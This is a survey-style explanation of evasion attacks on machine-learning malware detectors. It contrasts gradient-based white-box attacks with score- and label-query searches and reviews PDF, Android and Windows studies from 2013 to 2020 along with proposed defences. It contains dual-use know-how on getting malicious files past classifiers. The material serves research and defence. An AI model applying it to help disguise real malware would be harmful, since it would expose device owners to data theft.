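# Static gradient attacks and feedback-driven attacks on malware classifiers: what each assumes about attacker access

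## What an attacker can know about a malware classifier

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices it runs on, for example by stealing card numbers and other data, sending spam, or using up a machine's resources for someone else's profit. Antivirus products have long looked for signatures, which are patterns that match known malicious files. Many now add a malware classifier, a statistical model that learns from a large collection of labelled files to tell malicious files from benign (harmless) ones. The classifier can recognise malware that no analyst has yet seen, but it relies on regularities in its training files. In an evasion attack, an attacker tries to get a malicious file past the classifier by changing the file to show the regularities of benign software while keeping its harmful behaviour.

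An attacker needs a way to tell which changes to the malware will help it evade the detector. In a static gradient attack, the attacker uses the internals of a model they hold to compute the altered input once, offline. In a feedback-driven attack, the attacker submits a version to the target detector, sees the answer, and uses it to choose the next version. Each submission is called a query. How much either attack threatens a detector depends first on what the attacker can see of it.

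### How a file becomes a verdict

Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, released a malware detector for Windows programs that anyone can inspect. Its code reads a file without running it and computes 2,351 numbers, called features, including the file's size, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, which outside functions the program calls, and statistics about readable text. A model built from 100 decision trees turns these features into a score, which is higher the more the file resembles the malware in the training data. The detector labels the file malicious if the score reaches a threshold and benign otherwise.

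With the threshold at 0.871, the detector caught about 93% of the malicious test files and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones. A looser threshold caught 98.2% but let the false alarm rate rise towards 1%. That increase matters because benign files outnumber malicious ones on a network by about 80 to 1, a ratio cited by Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*. Among 8,000 benign and 100 malicious files, the looser threshold would catch about 98 of the malicious ones and raise up to 80 false alarms, while the stricter one would catch about 93 and raise at most 8. Nguyen and colleagues say production systems can tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.1% at most, and preferably 0.001% or lower.

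Moving a classifier's threshold is a crude way to correct specific errors. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes a commercial detector of malicious macros, the small programs inside office documents, that kept flagging 58 benign files. Most came from two financial tools that were essential to customers. Moving the threshold far enough to clear those files would have made the detector label almost every file benign.

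A threshold set to limit false alarms makes a classifier easier to evade. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that a file can look more like malware than like harmless software and still fall below such a threshold, so the attacker only has to make the file look doubtful enough, not harmless. The threshold also affects how far published results can be compared, because the attack success rate (the share of tested malicious inputs that the target accepts as benign after alteration) tends to be higher against the same model when the threshold is stricter about false alarms. Studies have not always set thresholds soundly. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier work either chose the threshold using the test files, which no real operator can do, or did not explain its choice. As a result,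 detection rates could be off by 35% or more in relative terms.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version of the benchmark, which covers 3.2 million files in six formats and computes 2,568 features. Its baseline model catches 94.48% of malicious files at a 1% false alarm rate. The collection also includes 6,315 malicious files that some 70 antivirus products all missed at first. When Joyce and colleagues substituted these for the ordinary malware, a summary measure of detection quality, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Some of that fall reflects the smaller share of malware in the harder test, but classifiers clearly miss a good deal of malware even without a gradient attack.

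### Files and lists of numbers

A classifier labels a file using only the features computed from it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses two terms for files and their features that have since become common. The problem space is the set of real objects, here working files. The feature space is the set of lists of numbers that represent those objects, and a feature mapping converts each object into its list.

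Computing a file's features is easy, but constructing a working program with chosen features is hard. Anyone can count how often each byte value occurs in a file, but a slightly different table of counts may match no working program, or many. Changing the file to alter one feature also usually disturbs others. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. They require an attack in the problem space to use only changes the attacker can really make, preserve what the program does, produce a result that looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and make changes that survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code.

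A static gradient attack on a classifier with hand-built features produces a list of feature values, and the attacker still has to find a file that matches them, which is a serious obstacle. A feedback-driven attack that submits real files avoids this step because every version is already a file and the target converts it to features. The attack may still produce a file that no longer works, so the attacker has to check for that.

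### The gradient and the attacker's objective

A model's gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the output would change if that number rose slightly. If a classifier's score is three times feature A minus twice feature B, its gradient is (3, −2). A small rise in A raises the score, and an equal rise in B lowers it by less. A neural network's gradient differs from one input to the next, but anyone who has the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can compute it exactly. With thousands of features, this saves a great deal of trial and error.

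Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the attacker's problem in a general form, which for evasion comes to this:

maximise ℓ(y, x′, w) over all x′ in Φ(x)

Here x is the original malicious input, x′ the altered one, y the true label and w the parameters of the classifier. The loss function ℓ measures how wrong the classifier is. Training adjusts w to reduce the loss on a fixed set of files. The attacker leaves w unchanged and alters the input to increase the loss. With the loss that Demontis and colleagues use, this means lowering the malicious input's score. Φ(x) is the set of allowed changes, which for images are usually too small to notice but for malware must preserve the program's behaviour.

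An attacker who does not know w can use the parameters of a surrogate instead, a model trained or obtained to stand in for the target. The resulting attack may transfer, meaning that it also succeeds against the target, depending partly on how closely the two models' gradients align. A feedback-driven attack pursues the same objective without any model's parameters. The attacker gets some indication of the loss from the target's answers and searches for inputs that raise it.

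Defenders also use the expression. In adversarial training, the defender looks for altered inputs that maximise the loss, labels them correctly and retrains the classifier until even these inputs produce little error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists this among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

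Not every model has a useful gradient. The EMBER baseline consists of decision trees, so its score changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker with a complete copy would still need a gradient-free method or a surrogate model with useful gradients.

### Levels of access

Demontis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. Anderson and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker gets from the model: gradients, a score or only a label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, adds the case of an attacker who gets no output from the model before sending the final input. Its example is malware sent to a victim whose detector the attacker cannot query. The table combines these levels.

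| What the attacker has | Static gradient attack | Feedback-driven attack |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the target | Needs them before the attack, unless a surrogate takes their place | Does without |
| Architecture (the type and layout of the model) | Needs it along with the parameters; otherwise it helps in building a surrogate | Does without |
| Training data | Does without; similar data can serve to train a surrogate | Does without |
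| Features | Needs, before the attack, those of the model it computes on | Does without if it submits real files |
| Score (score access) | Does without | Gains from it during the attack |
| Label (label-only access) | Does without | Needs at least this much during the attack |
| No answer at all | Still possible, with a copy or a surrogate | Impossible |

The rows do not rank attackers from weakest to strongest. An attacker who knows the features exactly but never gets an answer from the classifier is not, in general, better or worse placed than one who knows nothing about the features but gets a label for every file submitted. The two attacks differ as much in when they need access as in how much they need. A static gradient attack needs a model before it starts, while a feedback-driven attack needs answers as it runs.

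The defender decides some of these rows. Practically every classifier computes a score, as Anderson and colleagues note, but a product can show users only the label. A vendor can also keep the parameters secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the small secrets on which cryptography relies, but is clear that the attacker can still use queries and transfer. Suya and colleagues mention that rate limits, fees and the attacker's wish to avoid attention all limit the number of queries an attacker may make, called the query budget. They also describe the opposite case, a model that runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own hardware, where the parameters stay hidden but queries are unlimited.

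### Two confusions of terms

The word "static" has two meanings here. In malware analysis, static analysis examines a file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the file, normally in an isolated environment, and watches what it does. EMBER is a static detector in this sense. In "static gradient attack", the word means only that the attack is computed before the target returns any answer, so either kind of attack can target either kind of detector. Anderson and colleagues aimed a feedback-driven attack at a static detector. They also describe work by Rosenberg and colleagues, who prepared inputs on a surrogate and used them against a dynamic detector.

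"Black-box" causes more trouble, because the disagreement is about access itself. Demontis and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the features but may not query the target at all, while Anderson and colleagues use it for one who does not know the features but may query without limit. These assumptions are nearly opposite, so a success rate measured under one is little guide to success under the other. Suya and colleagues show that overlooking such differences can make a comparison misleading. In one case, they let an older attack use surrogate models, as the newer attack that had outperformed it did, and found that the claim made for the newer attack no longer held.

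The meaning of "white-box" also varies between sources. NIST uses it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Anderson and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows nothing about the model's structure but sees its scores, and they put attacks that use gradients in a separate category. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives its white-box attacker unrestricted access to the target, which the attack uses in practice to get scores and features. The safest convention is to call an attacker white-box if they know the target's parameters and can compute its gradients, and black-box if they do not know the parameters, and to state separately whether they are allowed to query the target.

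### Where the two types overlap

An attacker who has the target model's parameters can run a copy and get a score and a label for any input, as often as they like, without the defender seeing the queries. White-box access therefore includes everything that score access offers, so a white-box attacker can also mount a feedback-driven attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) formally describes the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one. This applies only to the model the attacker has, but a product may also use signatures and other scanners, and the copy gives no information about those.

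A white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one on the same model. When it does, Athalye and colleagues argue, the likely reason is that the gradients are useless, and the model may be no harder to fool than before. They examined nine published defences for image classifiers whose designers claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise misleading, and once the team worked around this, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed in part. Testers are therefore advised to try at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one that uses only labels, even when they have full access. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined a defence called SABRE whose designers had done neither. He corrected one line of their evaluation code, and SABRE's accuracy under attack dropped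 to zero. These results are for image classifiers, but the reasoning applies to any classifier whose designers judge it by gradient attacks alone.

Feedback-driven attacks can use gradients too. Suya and colleagues describe a large group of query attacks that estimate the target's gradient from its answers, some of them from labels alone. These attacks are still feedback-driven because each step depends on what the target has just returned.

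In a mixed case, the attacker trains a surrogate on the target's outputs. Anderson and colleagues describe an example by Hu and Tan, who probed a malware detector, trained a differentiable model to reproduce its outputs, and used that model's gradients to alter inputs. Hu and Tan reported complete success, but their attacker had to know the target's whole feature space. Suya and colleagues call such attacks hybrid and also include the reverse form, in which a surrogate supplies a better starting point for a query attack. McFadden and colleagues use a surrogate to train a program in how to alter files and when to submit them, and the program then queries a target that returns only labels.

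For hybrid attacks, we need to know when the attacker queried the target as well as how many times. An attack like Hu and Tan's first queries the target to train a surrogate, and may then do the final computation without contacting the target. Counting queries only from that final step would give zero and miss all the queries used to build the surrogate.

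## The first attacks on PDF malware classifiers, 2013 to 2017

Early versions of both kinds of attack targeted detectors of malicious PDF files. These files usually carry code that exploits a flaw in the program that opens them. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) gives three reasons why so much early work used PDFs. Malicious PDFs were the most dangerous kind of infected document from 2010 to 2014, many detectors for them already used machine learning, and adding content to a PDF takes little effort.

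Across four studies from 2013 to 2017, the assumed attacker went from knowing everything about the classifier to seeing only its verdicts. All four studies took malicious files from the public archive Contagio, and three attacked versions of the detector PDFrate. Defenders used the same few targets. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), for example, tested its ideas on PDFrate and a second detector, Hidost, because attacks on both already existed. The overlap makes the studies easier to compare, but their success rates come from a handful of research detectors and some old malware, so they are a poor guide to products in use today.

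### A gradient attack on lists of keyword counts

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) presented a gradient attack that could work on any classifier whose score has a gradient. Earlier methods had been limited mainly to linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The team collected 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs and randomly split them into equal training and test sets five times. They described each file by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in its structure.

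In the notation introduced earlier, the attacker's problem was:

minimise g(x′) subject to x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, and Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ d_max

Here g is the score that the classifier compares with its threshold. The first condition lets the counts rise but not fall, because removing content from a PDF can break it. The second limits the total number of added keywords to d_max, which the team varied from 0 to 50. Together, the two conditions define Φ(x), the set of allowed changes.

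An attacker with perfect knowledge had the features, the type of classifier and its learned parameters, and could compute the gradient of g directly. An attacker with limited knowledge had the features and the type of classifier, but not the parameters or the training data. This attacker trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, and labelled them with the target's own verdicts. The attack was therefore a hybrid, with 100 queries for each surrogate, all made before the gradient computation began. The target labelled almost every file correctly, so surrogates trained on the true labels gave similar results and the queries turned out to be unnecessary.

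The team tested neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the training examples on either side. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier could get almost every malicious file past a linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. SVMs with curved boundaries were harder to evade.

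The neural networks at first seemed much more robust, mainly because their scores hardly changed around most malicious inputs, so the gradient gave the attack no direction. When the team added a term that drew the attack towards inputs resembling known benign files, the attack succeeded against the networks much more often. Athalye and colleagues later found the same kind of false security in defences for image classifiers.

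Hiding the true model gave little protection. Biggio and colleagues describe attacks with limited knowledge, without the extra term, as only slightly less successful than attacks with perfect knowledge. According to Maiorca and colleagues, the attacker with limited knowledge evaded most of the classifiers after 30 to 40 changes, and all of them with enough changes.

The experimental setup made the attack easier, however, because the surrogate's training files came from the same collection as the target's, so the two models had learned from very similar data. The team also worked only in feature space. They found lists of counts that the classifiers accepted, and argued that turning them into PDFs would be straightforward, but did not build the files.

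They also suggested two defences without testing them. A designer could train the classifier to accept only inputs that closely resemble known benign files, or use adversarial training. They expected better security to come with more false alarms.

### PDFrate with parts of the system hidden

Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) used real files to attack PDFrate, a detector then running on a public website. PDFrate is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the training data and then vote. Its score is the share of its 1,000 trees that vote "malicious". It uses 202 features, of which its developers had described 135.

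The website returned this score for any file a visitor uploaded, so the attackers could have used it as a guide. They instead prepared every file offline and uploaded only the finished version, because an operator may notice repeated probing.

In all four of their scenarios, the attacker could compute the 135 published features and change 68 of them. The scenarios differed in whether the attacker had the training data and whether the attacker knew the classifier's type and settings. An attacker without the training data collected a substitute set of the same size from the web and from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. PDFrate was a random forest, and an attacker who did not know this trained an SVM instead.

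Šrndić and Laskov used two attacks. They could run the first, the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues, only on the SVM surrogates, because decision trees have no useful gradient. The second attack imitated benign files and used a local model's score to choose the best of several attempts. It used neither gradients nor answers from the target, so under the definitions used here it is neither a static gradient attack nor a feedback-driven one. But it needs the same access as a static gradient attack, because it runs entirely offline on a local model.

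They attacked with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, which should have been especially hard to disguise. Before the attack, all but three scored 100%. The table gives the median scores afterwards.

| What the attacker knew | Local model | Imitation attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | SVM, substitute data | 42% | about 34% |
| Features and classifier | Random forest, substitute data | 37% | Not possible |
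| Features and training data | SVM, original data | Between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| Features, classifier and training data | Random forest, original data | 28% | Not possible |

PDFrate's developers had not fixed a threshold for classifying a file as malicious. With a 50% threshold, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed as benign in every case except when an attacker who knew only the features used the imitation attack.

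With knowledge of the features alone, the gradient attack came within six percentage points of the best result, which required knowledge of all three parts. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowing the features mattered most, but they could not test this directly because they knew of no way to attack without that knowledge.

The results also show that a poor surrogate can still help the attacker. The SVM trained on substitute data labelled only 61% of the Contagio files correctly, where guessing would get about half right, but attacks computed on it still cut PDFrate's median score by about two thirds. The attacks were less effective against PDFrate than against the surrogates themselves, where the gradient attack moved every file well into the benign range.

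An attacker who sends no queries cannot see this gap. In the imitation attack with substitute data, the local random forest gave the altered files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave the same files 37%. With the original training data, the local estimate was 29% and PDFrate's score was 28%. An attacker with the original training data could therefore predict PDFrate's score reliably, and the attack was also somewhat stronger.

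Building real files exposed the inverse feature-mapping problem. PDFrate's features depend on one another, so the files only roughly matched the feature values that the attack had computed. An older attack fared much worse. PDFrate's developers had tested their system by giving a few important features random values typical of benign files, which severely reduced detection in feature space. When Šrndić and Laskov built real files from such values, most of the effect disappeared.

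The attackers' own method of producing files relied on PDFrate's simple way of reading PDFs, and Maiorca and colleagues point out that a better parser (the component that reads the file's structure) could easily counter it. Their survey classes the study as white-box, but this report does not, because the attackers never had PDFrate's trained model, even in the scenario where they could build a close copy.

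### Two defences for PDFrate

PDFrate's developers had proposed a simple form of adversarial training, using examples of one attack they expected. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that training a classifier against their own imitation attack restored its ability to detect that attack. But when they trained it against the developers' attack instead, it detected fewer than 10% of the files altered by the imitation attack. Defenders rarely know in advance which attack to train against.

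PDFrate's developers, Smutz and Stavrou, responded in *When a Tree Falls* (2016) with a defence that does not require predicting attacks. They observed that PDFrate's trees agree about most ordinary files but tend to disagree about disguised ones, so they added a third verdict, "uncertain", for files on which the vote is split. Median scores of 28% to 42% are split votes of this kind. In their tests, most evasion attempts, including nine scenarios from two earlier studies, received the new verdict, while the vast majority of files from a real network still received a clear one.

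An operator still has to decide what to do with the uncertain files. It is also less clear how well the idea works against an attack aimed at it. Smutz and Stavrou report that a group of SVMs built on the same principle weakened the gradient attack, but Maiorca and colleagues describe the gradient attack in that study as completely successful.

### Searching with the target's score

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) studied the case that Šrndić and Laskov had left open, in which the attacker has no model, no training data and only a rough idea of what kind of features the detector uses. The attacker can, however, submit many versions of a file and see the score of each.

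The search used the target's score to check whether a version looked less malicious than earlier ones. It used a sandbox, an isolated machine for running malware safely, to check whether the version still behaved like the original. It also reused what had worked on earlier files.

The targets were PDFrate and Hidost. Hidost is an SVM with a curved boundary and 6,087 features that record which elements appear in a PDF's structure. Its designers built it to resist evasion, and in their own test on 5,000 malicious files, the strongest imitation attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30.

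Xu and colleagues started with 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept 500, which they called seeds, that worked in their sandbox and that both detectors caught. The sandbox test eliminated the most files, because most of the malware showed no network activity. Of the 1,384 files that remained usable, PDFrate caught 1,378 and Hidost caught 502. Hidost therefore missed nearly two thirds of them before any attack, even though its designers had reported accuracy above 99.9% on their own data.

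For each of the 500 seeds, the search found a working version that evaded PDFrate, and it did the same for Hidost. On one desktop computer, the search took just under six days for PDFrate (about 16 minutes per seed) and about two days for Hidost (5 minutes per seed). Sandbox checks took most of that time.

The study does not report the number of queries, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The sandbox could check about 1,000 versions an hour. If each version went once to the sandbox and once to the classifier, the attack used at most about 270 queries per seed against PDFrate and about 80 against Hidost. Reusing earlier successes lowered these averages, so an attacker disguising a single file might need many more.

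These queries were free and alerted nobody because Xu and colleagues ran both detectors on their own computer, to avoid burdening the public services with automated submissions. For PDFrate, they used a copy that Šrndić and Laskov had built from the 135 published features. An attacker targeting the PDFrate website would have had to send the same queries to its operator.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether files that had evaded one detector would evade the other. Files that had evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds (77.6%), but files that had evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. They attribute the difference to the detectors' features, since changes large enough to affect Hidost's also disturbed PDFrate's, but the reverse was rarely true. A feedback-driven attack on one detector can therefore produce files that evade another the attacker has never queried,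 though how often this works depends heavily on which detector is attacked first.

Xu and colleagues considered hiding the classifier's score or adding random noise to it, which would make their search much harder and perhaps impossible. They doubted this would be enough, since an attacker might still transfer evasive files from another classifier or build a surrogate. An operator could also retrain the classifier on the files that attackers submit, but without reliable labels this would give attackers a way to corrupt the training data. Xu and colleagues preferred features tied more closely to what a file does.

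### Searching with accept or reject

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, tested attacks in which the attacker cannot see the classifier's score. In their example, an attacker emails infected PDFs to their own account and sees only whether the email provider's scanner lets them through. The provider may block the sender after too many attempts.

Each version got two yes-or-no results, one for whether the target accepted it and one for whether a sandbox still found it malicious. Neither result alone shows how close a version is to success. Dang and colleagues created a graded measure of progress by comparing how early in a series of versions each result changed.

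They used the same 500 seeds and local versions of PDFrate and Hidost that returned only a label. The attack again succeeded for every seed against both. Against PDFrate, most seeds needed no more than 494 queries, and the hardest needed up to 786. Random trial and error, the simplest alternative they tried, needed up to 450 times as many queries. Finding a version that evaded Hidost took 5 minutes on average, the same as in the study by Xu and colleagues, but with ten machines instead of one.

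Dang and colleagues also compared their label-only search with the score-guided search, allowing about 2,500 queries per seed and making both detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, stricter. At the strictest PDFrate setting, the label-only search succeeded for 35% of seeds and the score-guided search for 26%. Against a stricter Hidost, the label-only search succeeded for 62% and the score-guided search for 50%.

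The result shows that hiding the score was not enough to protect either detector. It does not show that a label is more useful to an attacker than a score, because the searches differed in other ways. In the comparison, the score-guided search ran without reusing earlier successes, which had helped it in its original form. The label-only search also made more use of the sandbox. Xu and colleagues had used the sandbox mainly to discard broken files, while Dang and colleagues used its results to measure progress, which they suspect explains their advantage.

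The stricter thresholds helped more. PDFrate normally labels a file malicious when at least half of the classifier's trees vote malicious. The label-only attack still succeeded for every seed when the threshold was 45%, but it succeeded for only 68% of seeds at a threshold of 40% and 35% of seeds at a threshold of 35%. PDFrate's developers had reported that thresholds from 20% to 80% made little difference to accuracy on ordinary files, but Dang and colleagues did not measure the false alarms that the stricter settings caused.

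By 2017, an attacker could evade a detector without using gradients or knowing its features, but needed hundreds of answers from it for each file. Later researchers reduced that number, while others adapted gradient attacks to neural networks that take programs as input. Repeated queries can also help a defender spot an attack. Dang and colleagues suggested that a detector could store the files it receives and look for long runs of similar ones, but they did not test this. That defense would have done little against the attack by Šrndić and Laskov, who uploaded only their finished files.

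## Gradients meet programs that must still run, 2016 to 2020

PDFrate's decision trees had no useful gradient, so a gradient attack on it needed a surrogate model. Neural networks removed that obstacle. Training one requires computing how its error changes with each parameter, and much the same calculation shows how its output changes with each input number. Researchers had already used such gradients to fool image classifiers, and could adapt those methods once malware detectors were neural networks too.

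Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial EXEmples* that neural networks appeal to developers because they can learn features from the raw bytes of labelled files. Otherwise, experts must design useful features by hand, possibly a new set for each file type. The paper adds that using networks this way also exposes detectors to attacks first popularised on images.

These attacks required a differentiable model, meaning one whose output varies smoothly enough with its input to have a gradient, and an attacker who knew the model's parameters and features. Researchers in the early studies trained their own target models, so they already had the parameters and features. They had more trouble with differentiability and with ensuring that the altered program still ran, a constraint that image attacks never faced.

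### Android apps as yes-or-no features

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted an attack on image classifiers to Android malware. They knew of no suitable public neural detector, so they trained their own on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests internet access.

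An attack on an image can change every pixel slightly, but an attack on yes-or-no features can only switch them on or off. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so a full switch may have less effect than the gradient predicts, or the opposite effect. Grosse and colleagues limited the attack to 20 changes per app, in a collection where the average app has 48 features. All the changes were additions that they judged harmless to the app's behaviour.

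The attacker had full white-box access and sent no queries to anyone else's detector. Across all 35 networks in the study, the attack's success rate ranged from 35% to 84%, with most results between 60% and 80%. For further tests, the team trained a network with two layers of 200 units on three different proportions of malware. The attack succeeded for 63% to 69% of the malicious apps that these versions had caught. The later conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), gives 63% as its main result. The original image attack had fooled a classifier of handwritten digits up to 97% of the time.

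The three networks wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 4% of benign apps, at least 13 times the rate that Nguyen and colleagues consider tolerable in production. A stricter threshold would probably have made evasion easier. But the team measured success on altered lists of features, relied on its restrictions to keep the apps working, and reported no tests of running apps.

Their defences had mixed results. Training on fewer features usually made the networks easier to fool, with attack success as high as 99%, apparently because each remaining feature had more influence on the classification. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of plain labels, cut success to 38.5% in the best case, but the new network missed more of the unaltered malware. The same defence had cut success to about 5% on images. Adversarial training with 100 altered apps reduced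 success from 73% to 67% in one case, but training with 250 raised it to 79%. The team tried only one round of retraining and expected repeated rounds to work better.

### A network that reads raw bytes

A network that takes the file itself as input seems to avoid the problem of turning features back into a program. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) attacked MalConv, a network of this kind that Raff and colleagues had designed to classify Windows programs from their bytes. The attackers built and trained their own copy, so they again had complete knowledge of the target.

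They collected 9,195 malicious and 4,000 benign programs, trained the network on half of them, and attacked 200 malicious files from the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the results. Up to 60% of the files evaded the network after changes to less than 1% of the bytes it read. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so using the gradient helped.

Even this network was not differentiable all the way back to the file. Its first layer is a lookup table that replaces each of the 256 possible byte values with eight learned numbers. The network has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but not with respect to the byte itself. A byte cannot change by a fraction, and neighbouring byte values may have unrelated meanings. The gradient may therefore point towards a combination of numbers that corresponds to no byte, so the attack has to use an approximation.

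Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledged that evasion may have been easier because their dataset was small and their network read only half as much of each file as the original MalConv. Their network was also a fairly weak detector. Before any attack, it caught about 85% of malware on average, with large differences between the three splits.

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, tested how much the dataset mattered. They trained MalConv on 12.5 million programs and on a sample of 8,598 that resembled the earlier study's. They also used a published version trained on the EMBER data. Their implementation of the attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues failed on all 400 malicious files they tested. This was not an exact replication, because the two teams' networks filled the unused input after a short file differently, but the earlier result is not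 very robust if it depends on this detail.

Suciu and colleagues then tried a simpler attack that computed the gradient only once. At the largest change they allowed, it succeeded for 1% of files against the network trained on the small sample, 33% against the EMBER version and 71% against the network trained on 12.5 million programs. They suggest that this last network was the easiest to fool because it had learned more about sequences of bytes, which made a single gradient more informative. They also blame MalConv's design, which ignores where in a file a pattern occurs.

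Both studies tested only files below a certain size. In a separate sample of 200 malicious programs, Suciu and colleagues found that 13% were too large for this kind of attack, so the success rates do not apply to all malware.

### When no program matches the gradient

For detectors with hand-built features, the inverse feature-mapping problem is more serious. Suppose a classifier uses two yes-or-no features, A and B, and computes:

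score = 1 − 2A + 3B

The classifier labels a program malicious if its score is 0 or more. A malicious program with neither feature A nor feature B scores 1. The gradient is (−2, 3), so adding A lowers the score and adding B raises it. A gradient attack therefore adds only A, which lowers the score to −1, and the classifier labels the program benign.

Now suppose that A cannot work without B, so every working program with A also has B. No working program matches the attack's answer. The closest one has both features and a score of 2, so it looks more malicious than the original. If the weight of B were 0.5 instead of 3, the same program would score −0.5 and still evade detection.

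Pierazzi and colleagues call B a side-effect feature, one that changes only because the program has to remain valid. They write the features of the altered program as:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here z is the original program, T the changes made to it, and φ the mapping from programs to features. The original features are x, the change the gradient attack computes is δ, and the side effects are η. In the example, x is (0, 0), δ is (1, 0) and η is (0, 1). Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attacker, and their effect is usually infeasible to calculate in advance.

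Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real program can evade the classifier only if some allowed change in feature space also evades it. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every allowed feature change in a working program, which is realistic for the pixels of an image but rarely for software. A success rate measured in feature space may therefore be too high. If an attack finds the most benign-looking features allowed, the real program can look no more benign than those features.

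Researchers disagree about how much this hinders attackers. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) says that it makes classical white-box attacks on program files impossible, and that attacks on real files are therefore almost always black-box. That may be true of attacks that need an exact gradient from the verdict back to the file, but approximations can work. Šrndić and Laskov's PDFs only roughly matched the computed features and still lowered PDFrate's scores considerably. *PAD* (2023), a study of defences for malware detectors, reports preliminary tests in which side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a refined set of DREBIN features. The difficulty seems to depend on how closely a detector's features are tied to one another.

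### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack: available transformations, preserved behaviour, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing (routine clean-up). Preserved behaviour is hard to verify because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers must choose a set of tests that both programs have to pass. Plausibility usually requires human judgement. Robustness to preprocessing is formally defined as A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A that the attacker expects, where T(z) is the program z after the attacker's transformations.

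The table compares the four main early attacks on the last three, largely following Pierazzi and colleagues' assessment. All four defined their available changes.

| Attack | Access | Preserved behaviour | Plausibility | Robustness to preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | White-box | Yes, by limiting the changes | Not assessed | No |
| Kolosnjaji and colleagues | White-box | Yes, by limiting the changes | Not considered | No |
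| Xu and colleagues | Score access | Yes, checked in a sandbox | Files still open in a reader | No |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | White-box | Yes, by design, with a basic test | Argued from the design | Yes, for the listed steps |

Pierazzi and colleagues judged that none of the first three attacks met every condition. They hoped to improve on those attacks, but Kolosnjaji and colleagues had themselves warned that a simple inspection of the file could reveal changes like the ones they made. A defender might therefore stop some of these attacks by cleaning up files before classification, without retraining the classifier.

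To show that an attack could meet all four conditions, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious. They attacked two classifiers, with full knowledge of both. The first was the original DREBIN detector, a linear SVM whose gradient is its list of weights and so is the same for every app. The second was Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN hardened by spreading the weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features.

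The original detector caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, while Sec-SVM, the hardened version, caught only 4,108. Sec-SVM missed nearly a third of the malware before any attack, although the team attributes part of the loss to their implementation. They attacked the apps that each classifier had caught, aiming for a score either just past the threshold or well within the benign range.

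Every app that Pierazzi and colleagues' tools produced evaded its classifier. The tools failed on 10% to 27% of the apps, depending on the classifier and the target score, so counting those failures gives success rates of about 73% to 90%. Pierazzi and colleagues exclude the failures from their success rate because they blame bugs in research software, which a determined attacker might fix. Computing the desired features took almost no time. Building the altered app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

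Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as its designers intended, but the resulting apps differed little in size and other overall statistics from those that evaded the original detector. Because one change to a program can alter many features at once, counting altered features exaggerated how much protection the defence gave.

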